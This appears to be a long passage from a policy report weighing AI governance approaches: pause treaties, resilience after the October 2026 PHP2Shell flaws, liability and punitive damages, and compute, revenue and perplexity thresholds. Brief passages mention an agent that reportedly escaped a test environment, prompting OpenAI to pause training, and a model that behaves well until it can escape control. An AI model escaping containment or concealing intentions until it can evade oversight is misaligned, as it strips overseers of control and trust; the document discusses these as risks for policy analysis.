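A halt lasting decades would give up the benefits of better models, including medical advances that might have saved many lives. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that strict precaution can push development into countries with less oversight. They also think this approach gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

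Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep existing models and could still build specialised ones for purposes such as drug discovery. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the loss. The strength of their reply depends on whether the risk is that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower figure, though a much smaller chance of extinction could still outweigh much medical progress.

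### Surveillance and concentrated power

The treaty would require governments to track chips, question scientists and decide which research is legal. The Internet Governance Project warns that an effective pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. It also fears that governments will come to treat AI as a weapon and invoke national security to put state power ahead of individual rights. It cites the American government's decades-long effort to keep strong encryption from civilians to protect its own ability to spy. The June order against Anthropic is a smaller, more recent cause for concern, because officials stopped two models without publishing their reasons.

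Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow mandates and transparency as safeguards. But they mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is persuasive only if such a system is a real prospect, because otherwise the world would accept the surveillance for very little benefit.

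### The advantage to whoever defects

A country that stops while its rivals continue loses its lead and may gain no safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a serious problem for any purely national ban. The Internet Governance Project goes further, arguing that even if inspectors could detect every violation, no coalition could force a large and powerful state to comply.

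Barnett answers that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also be frightened enough to enforce the rules abroad. This is plausible if the country breaking the rules is small, but much less convincing if it is a nuclear power, since bombing its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. An agreement between the two largest powers would have to depend mainly on each believing that it is safer in the treaty than outside it.

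There is some movement in that direction. On 6 December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "truly global, verifiable pause" if China takes part, and two days later Beijing called for global regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026). Beijing's call falls well short of agreeing to a pause, and suspicion remains. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that the company had filed to sell shares only days earlier.

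### Keeping the option without using it

Barnett's best answer to all these objections is that keeping the option to stop development is far less burdensome than using it. He proposes measures that would not stop anyone from training a model. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. They would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, make developers report their models' abilities, and start talking to China.

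Winter and Bullock are more optimistic but reach a similar position. They expect the benefits of advanced AI to outweigh its risks, but think governments need years to build the capacity to regulate it. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They believe these measures would burden companies very little. Barnett's hardware measures are more intrusive, particularly for a small firm that wants its own chips.

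Barnett's own table implies that the less burdensome measures are limited, because they mostly address hardware and the lack of information and leave open the five pathways he rates almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, and companies would keep training stronger models. Governments can therefore preserve the option to stop development without heavy burdens only for a while, after which they have to use it or risk losing it. Barnett admits that nobody can identify that moment in advance, because current tests do not reliably show how close a model is to being dangerous. He concludes that governments should act early, which brings back the burdens that these measures were meant to avoid.

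Barnett concedes that his measures are less useful to governments that accept much lower assurance, and therefore less safety. A state that relies on lawsuits after harm occurs, or on developers reporting the results of their own safety frameworks, may have little use for a worldwide register of chips.

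## The view that resilience and liability must handle what rules miss

Other people would accept the lower assurance that Barnett warns about. Some would put most of the effort into society's defences, while others would rely on courts, insurers and existing agencies, because companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to be careful.

### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

The case for building defences starts from the falling cost of matching what earlier AI models could do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. At the frontier, the rising cost of training leaves governments only a few companies to watch. The first model with a fixed ability is also expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then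 falls steeply. Toner says a task can go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a laptop within a couple of years.

Keeping a given AI capability out of terrorists' hands gets harder every year, because the resources needed to build it keep shrinking. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Even so, enforcement took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner imagines what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

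Toner's alternative is to use the delay. When a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders learn what criminals will be able to do once similar models become widely available. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and better tests can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. But a government gains very little by delaying the spread if it does nothing with the time.

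Toner's view is compatible with much of Barnett's argument. She accepts that tracking large clusters is more realistic than tracking small ones, and doubts that adaptation would help much against AI systems that escape human control.

### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect models to keep improving quickly and to stay widely available, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what the models can do. For example, AI might speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years.

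They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They want to reform those institutions so that society gets the benefits sooner and copes better with the harms. They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own development, because in their study of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

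If they are right about the pace, society has more time to prepare than Barnett fears. Their argument is weakest on attackers, who don't have to wait for institutions. A criminal can use a new hacking tool the day he gets it, against a hospital that may need a year to replace its old software.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give the fullest account of what preparing would involve in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They assume that some people have the capability and ask what else could change to limit the damage.

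They group possible measures by when each takes effect. Society can try to avoid a harmful use, defend against it if someone attempts it anyway, and remedy the damage if the defence fails. The table applies these stages to two dangers and includes some measures that Toner suggests.

| Stage | Cyberattack on a hospital | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Prosecute attackers; withhold details of a flaw until a fix is ready | Check who orders synthetic DNA, and refuse dangerous sequences |
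| Defend against it | Fix vulnerable software; separate critical systems from the internet | Detect outbreaks early; distribute protective equipment |
| Remedy the damage | Restore records from backups; move patients elsewhere | Treat the sick; produce a vaccine quickly |

Most of these measures work regardless of who trained the model or where the attacker got it, so they can help where a law has failed to bind the right people. They also work against attackers who don't use AI. Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess new risks, develop responses and put them in place, because each new capability may make an old defence inadequate.

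### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The nearest thing to a full-scale test came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, the name journalists and security researchers gave to two flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, in how PHP handled memory and errors, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts how a developer fixing another problem in 2024 noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. Nobody knew a practical way to attack it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. PHP's small security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months.

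AI made the problem more urgent. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects. On 11 August Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. The Foundation made a fix its top priority. The fix took about ten weeks, during which the PHP team quietly prepared the largest web-hosting companies to protect their servers before the public announcement.

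The flaws' reference numbers leaked online on 20 October, the day before the fixes came out. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation also temporarily limited access to their sites.

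The attacks mostly failed at first. On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen one succeed. By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but had set up those servers to make the attack easy, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security company had seen at least six successful attacks. Another, Dream, said that a suspected Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, after the fixes were public. The group had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, it only left itself a way back in. It used the other two to attack a network affiliated with the US government, where it obtained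 passwords and private keys and probably still had access.

In November, PHP's developers had to fix seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### How far the PHP case supports resilience

The case supports Toner's idea of using a head start. Defenders used AI to find the flaws before attacks became widespread, and they had time to prepare the biggest hosts. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) credits this coordination with probably preventing many break-ins.

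Luck also played a part. Whittaker notes that the flaws were hard to exploit, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster. No one can say how many servers escaped because of the preparation and how many because the attack was difficult. People in the industry still disagree about whether the emergency was real. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discussed that dispute in December.

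The head start was also less secure than it looked. Amazon found an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the fixes. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second is plausible because Calif and OpenAI found the same flaw on the same day. When several groups have similar models, the first to find a flaw may not have long to fix it.

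The two years before the audit are the most discouraging part for anyone who relies on slow institutions to soften AI's effects. The Foundation calls its delay "a structural failure" caused by its security team's decision-making and a lack of resources. Both are contingent gaps, since majority voting and more money would have helped. The security team is changing how it decides, and the Foundation hired more people during 2026. But the companies that depend on free software often pay little towards it, and AI has increased the work. Between July and October the team also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

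We can learn much less from the case about irreversible harm. A bank can take its website down for a day, install a fix and restore its records, but nobody can do that with a population exposed to a new virus. In 2020, it took drug companies about 11 months from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome to get the first vaccine from a Western manufacturer authorised. That was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people caught the disease in the meantime.

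Society can also tolerate fewer failures in biological defence than in cybersecurity. The PHP response looks like a success even though attackers got into at least 24 firewalls. A biological defence that failed as rarely might still allow a catastrophe, because a pathogen spreads from the first failure. Some of the PHP damage was also irreversible, because an intruder still knows how an organisation's network is laid out after the organisation changes its stolen passwords.

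Toner concedes that adaptation may not be enough if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. Bernardi and colleagues are more ambitious and include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. Societies can do some things to prepare for that, such as keeping people able to run essential services without AI, but these preparations would not help against a system that could overcome every defence at once.

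### The case for acting after harm

Calling for resilience does not settle who should pay for it. The PHP Foundation, for example, had to ask companies for donations. Liability settles the question more directly, because whoever carelessly causes damage has to compensate the victims.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for relying on remedies of this kind. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he points out that courts and agencies already have many powers that apply to AI, from product liability to recalls and fraud cases. Officials who write rules before anything has gone wrong have to guess which harms will occur, and a wrong guess may block useful products. Remedies after the fact let them respond to harms that have happened.

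Negligence law has an important advantage over a statute like SB 53 because it does not need a list of dangers drawn up in advance. A court can ask whether a reasonable developer would have acted as the defendant did, so the law could cover an accident that no legislator had imagined. It does much less about diffuse harm, where a victim may have nobody to sue.

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, trusts courts less than Thierer does. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes letting developers choose to follow standards set by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal assumes that developers fear such lawsuits enough to accept supervision to avoid them. Some victims could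 no longer sue the developer, so the proposal's value depends on how demanding the private standards are.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is trying this approach on the largest developers. It enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices that long predates modern AI. A company may break that law by advertising a product as safer than it is. It may also break it by doing something likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury.

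The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

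Under existing law, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents about incidents like the Hugging Face breach, while it is unclear whether California could have required a report on that breach. The FTC can also compare a developer's marketing with its internal records and hold it to its public promises of strong safeguards.

The law is less well suited to the danger. It protects consumers, but the July breach hit another company, and a model used only inside its developer's offices may have no consumers at all. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban. Instead, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. This works better for misleading advertising than for a one-time accident.

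### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a company only to the extent that the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court might order. It can ignore the part of the harm that exceeds its wealth, so it will spend too little on preventing harm.

Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The developer has $10 billion and would lose all of it if the harm occurred.

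| Whose point of view | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion | Yes |
| Developer that must pay whenever its model causes harm | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million | No |
| Developer that must pay only if it was careless | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | No |

The precaution saves society five times its cost, but a developer that cares only about money will not take it. The second row describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. The third row describes negligence, under which the developer saves more by taking the required precaution because it then owes nothing even if the accident happens. Shavell showed that negligence can therefore keep firms careful at lower levels of wealth. In this example, the precaution becomes worthwhile for a firm with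 at least $200 billion to lose under strict liability, or $100 billion under negligence.

Alphabet, which owns Google, has more to lose than a start-up worth $10 billion, so a $1 trillion judgment would hurt it far more. Liability therefore works least well on smaller developers, at least when the harm is small enough that a rich company could pay for it. If the harm is human extinction, no court will remain to order a developer of any size to pay.

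Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for the 2011 disaster. The company could not meet the cost, and the government took control of it in 2012 and has supported the compensation payments since.

Insurance is the usual remedy. If a law made developers buy it, insurers would have a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. Few firms will buy enough by choice, because they would be paying to cover losses that bankruptcy already lets them escape. Insurers are also wary of covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording for ordinary business policies that excludes harm from generative AI. And no private insurer could pay a claim of $1 trillion, so compulsory insurance would help liability deter more harms, but not the largest ones.

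### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Some models will cause accidents small enough for a company to pay for. If such an accident shows that the developer also risked one too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, to reflect that larger risk. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

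In the same example, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion harm has an expected cost of $10 billion. Suppose the model also has a 5% chance of causing a small accident for similar reasons. To make the developer face the full expected cost, the court would have to add $200 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, since 5% of $200 billion is $10 billion. If the $1 billion precaution halves both chances, it now saves the developer $5 billion in expected punitive damages. That equals the saving to society, so the developer has a reason to take it.

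This developer has only $10 billion, so it could not pay the punitive damages either. The remedy works better for smaller risks. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the award would be $2 billion, which the developer could pay. For larger risks Weil has to rely on insurance, but California and New York do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so legislatures there would have to change the law.

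The US Constitution is another obstacle because it limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Courts may consider the potential harm to the person suing, but the catastrophe Weil describes would mostly hurt other people. Many states now require proof of malice for punitive damages, and a legislature could remove that requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limits.

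Bryan Choi, a law professor, objects to strict liability itself. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he prefers negligence because it directs attention to what the people building a system did. Weil replies that the science of AI safety is so immature that a court may be unable to say which precautions a careful developer should have taken. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows more, has to work that out. But under Weil's punitive damages, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which is at least as hard as deciding which precautions were needed.

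The scheme also needs a small accident to happen before the disaster, with causes similar enough that preventing one would help prevent the other. Misuse may provide such warnings, but a model that behaved well until it could escape control might not.

The Hugging Face breach resembles the cases Weil has in mind, since a small loss pointed to a much greater danger. If Hugging Face sued and proved a loss of $1 million, a court that kept within the Supreme Court's usual ratio could add about $9 million in punitive damages. That is too little to change how a company of OpenAI's size tests its models.

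## Can rules be written before a capability exists?

Courts can wait for an accident before deciding what a careful developer should have done, but legislators who want to prevent the accident have to describe it beforehand. That is hard when the AI capability that would cause it does not exist yet. Scholars studied this problem long before anyone connected it to AI.

### Why law falls behind technology

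In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments face a dilemma over any new technology. Early on, they could easily change its course, but nobody knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct once they knew more.

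In 2011 the law professor Gary Marchant described a related difficulty, the "pacing problem". Technology changes faster and faster, while statutes are written as if the world were fixed, and legislatures, agencies and courts take longer to revise them. A faster legislature would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would not know what to put in it.

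Policymakers risk acting either too early or too late on AI. This evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Ziosi presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. This approach works only if legislators get the evidence while it is still relevant.

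In *Incomplete Law* (2003), the law professor Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu argue that no statute can specify every future case, so lawmakers must decide who gets the power to fill the gaps. A court acts only when somebody brings a case, usually after the harm. A regulator can write new rules and intervene earlier, but it costs more and may forbid harmless things. Pistor and Xu favour regulators when the expected harm is large and officials can describe in general terms the conduct that leads to it. The potential harm from AI is large enough, but it is much less certain that officials can describe the conduct.

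### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to become law, and some of its main rules still do not apply.

| Date | Step in the law | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no specific duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since June 2020 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree to cover general-purpose AI but leave the details for later | OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days earlier |
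| December 2023 | Negotiators settle on the threshold of 10^25 operations | GPT-4 was nine months old |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI released its first reasoning models the next month |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month |
| July and August 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk rules; the AI Office gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already in use |
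| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are due to apply | |

Much of this delay has causes other than unknown capabilities. Companies were already using software to screen job applicants in 2021, so the high-risk rules cover something familiar. The Commission proposed postponing them largely because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. This is the problem Marchant describes, and more staff or an earlier start on the standards would have reduced it. Even the missing duties for general-purpose models were partly an oversight, since GPT-3 was ten months old when the Commission published its original proposal.

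The compute threshold is a better example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the negotiators chose a measure of training nine months before a large share of progress began to come from computation at run time. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, so they get better results by using more computation at that stage. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, combines many tests into one capability index. It found that the best scores on the index rose by 14 points a year after these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

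### Studies that report on last year's models

Careful tests of danger have the same difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt tasks in a real laboratory that resemble the steps of building a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not significant.

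So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the data are consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

The participants did this work in the summer of 2025. By the time the results came out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models. The trial had not tested these models, so a regulator could not treat its results as reassurance about them.

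Anthropic (2026) described the same lag that month, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the uncertainty, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

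Anthropic's experience also shows how difficult it is to write detailed rules far in advance. Its first policy, in September 2023, set out a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company defined the lower levels in detail but left the later ones mostly blank because it could not say what safeguards models several generations away would need. A legislature had little chance of specifying safeguards that the models' own developer could not.

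The lag in the studies is partly a matter of choice, though. Drug trials often take years, but regulators can still use the results because the company may not sell the drug until the results are available. AI developers do not have to wait, but a law could require them to, and a trial like Hong's would then be finished in time for the decision it was meant to inform. In that case, the delay would have been about eight months, from the start of the trial to publication. Such a rule would still not cover a model that its developer was already using internally.

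### Training computation

Direct tests are slow and ambiguous, so legislators rely on proxies that officials can measure quickly. The most common proxy is the amount of computation used to train a model, and it goes out of date in two ways.

The first is that a threshold that covered only a handful of models when legislators chose it will eventually cover many ordinary ones. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate it increases tenfold in about 19 months. The highest estimate so far, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times the American threshold.

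Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of each operation, has the opposite effect. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes training after a model has learned to predict text. One reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold.

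Some of the most capable models in the world probably fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. McCandlish also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident unregulated, though the definition of a critical safety incident would probably have excluded it anyway. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25 operations, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, a threshold ten times lower would offset about two years of that progress.

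No training threshold accounts for computation at run time. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, but it does not count the computation a customer uses to run the finished model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when they get more computation per task than they had in training. A customer with a large budget might therefore get a model to do things its developer never saw it do. Testers can also use more computation, but they have to set a limit, and a determined attacker may exceed it.

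### Revenue

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Revenue is easy to check and shows who can afford to comply, but it has little to do with danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in 2025. If such a company trained a frontier model, SB 53 would not require it to have a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

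Revenue also rises after a model succeeds. A start-up could train a dangerous model in January, earn its first billion dollars by December, and not count as a large developer under the Act until the following year.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as a proxy for what the model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by this measure.

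A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over a long text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

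Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

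Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss doesn't capture what models learn through reinforcement learning. Loss is also easy to game, and limiting it would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

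OpenAI's history supports the first objection. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

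Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

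A developer could game the limit by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was meant to game the limit or was an honest change of method. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and progress might then jump when someone lifted or broke it.

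Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think developers could amend an imperfect standard over time, and that even a temporary slowdown would be worthwhile. This is a reasonable case for using perplexity as one measure among several, but a weak one for writing a single perplexity score into a statute, because amending it might take years.

### How fast the target is moving

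Perplexity is more useful for measuring how fast models are improving. Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), uses the scores OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

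This pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this kind of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements.

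Either explanation makes it hard for a legislature to time its rules. If AI is speeding up AI research, the pace may increase again. If a backlog caused the jump, a legislature that had based its timetable on the three quiet years before it would have been unprepared.

### What more flexible rules give up

Legislators can partly address this by writing laws that are easier to change. Pistor and Xu's theory points to delegated rulemaking, in which a statute sets the aim and an agency fills in the details. The AI Act already does this for its compute threshold, which the Commission can change by a "delegated act". Such a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

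American drug law shows that officials can write a rule before the thing it governs exists. Illegal drug makers used to alter the opioid fentanyl slightly to produce variants that were not on the government's list of banned drugs. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used a delegated power to ban the whole family temporarily, including variants that nobody had made yet, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. The ban could cover future variants because they share a chemical core that a rule can describe. Nobody has found a similar feature in AI models that reliably distinguishes the dangerous ones.

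The fentanyl ban also covers some substances that may be harmless or medically useful, and critics say it has made research harder. Delegation generally carries this risk, because it lets unelected officials write broad rules and change them while companies are making plans. In the United States, a vague grant of power over AI might also not survive in court, because since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

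A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, can keep a bad rule from becoming entrenched, but it can also end a good one. Congress had set an expiry date for the programme under which federal inspectors checked security at high-risk chemical plants. When it failed to renew the programme in July 2023, the inspectors lost their authority even though the danger remained. For AI, a sunset clause would force legislators to review an old threshold, but it would not help them predict new capabilities.

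Outcome-based duties do not need to describe the technology. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". It covers industrial robots and lithium batteries without mentioning either, and an accused employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Under such a law, companies may learn only in court what was reasonable. The approach also relies on a long record of accidents from which inspectors can learn what good practice is. AI developers have no such record for catastrophic harm, and Anthropic's zone of ambiguity suggests that they would struggle to show whether they had met the duty.

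A precautionary approach decides in advance who bears the burden when it is unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its models without being sure that they had crossed the capability threshold requiring them. The AI Act similarly presumes that certain models pose systemic risk and leaves the developer to argue otherwise.

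Anthropic says it could manage its May 2025 precautions, but it may not be able to manage stricter ones. It cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic's new policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of its published safety goals are not binding. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". A company that takes precautions alone bears the whole burden, so companies are likely to take fewer voluntary precautions as that burden grows. A law could spread the burden across competitors, but everyone would then also wait longer for models that turn out to be safe.

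### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence mostly supports the case for better rules, as long as a regulator has the power to revise them. Much of the EU's delay was avoidable. Legislators can also write a broad reporting duty or a grant of authority without knowing what the next model will do, but detailed safeguards for models several generations away require that kind of knowledge. Anthropic could not have filled in the levels it left blank in 2023 even with more money or better drafting, so that gap is structural for now.

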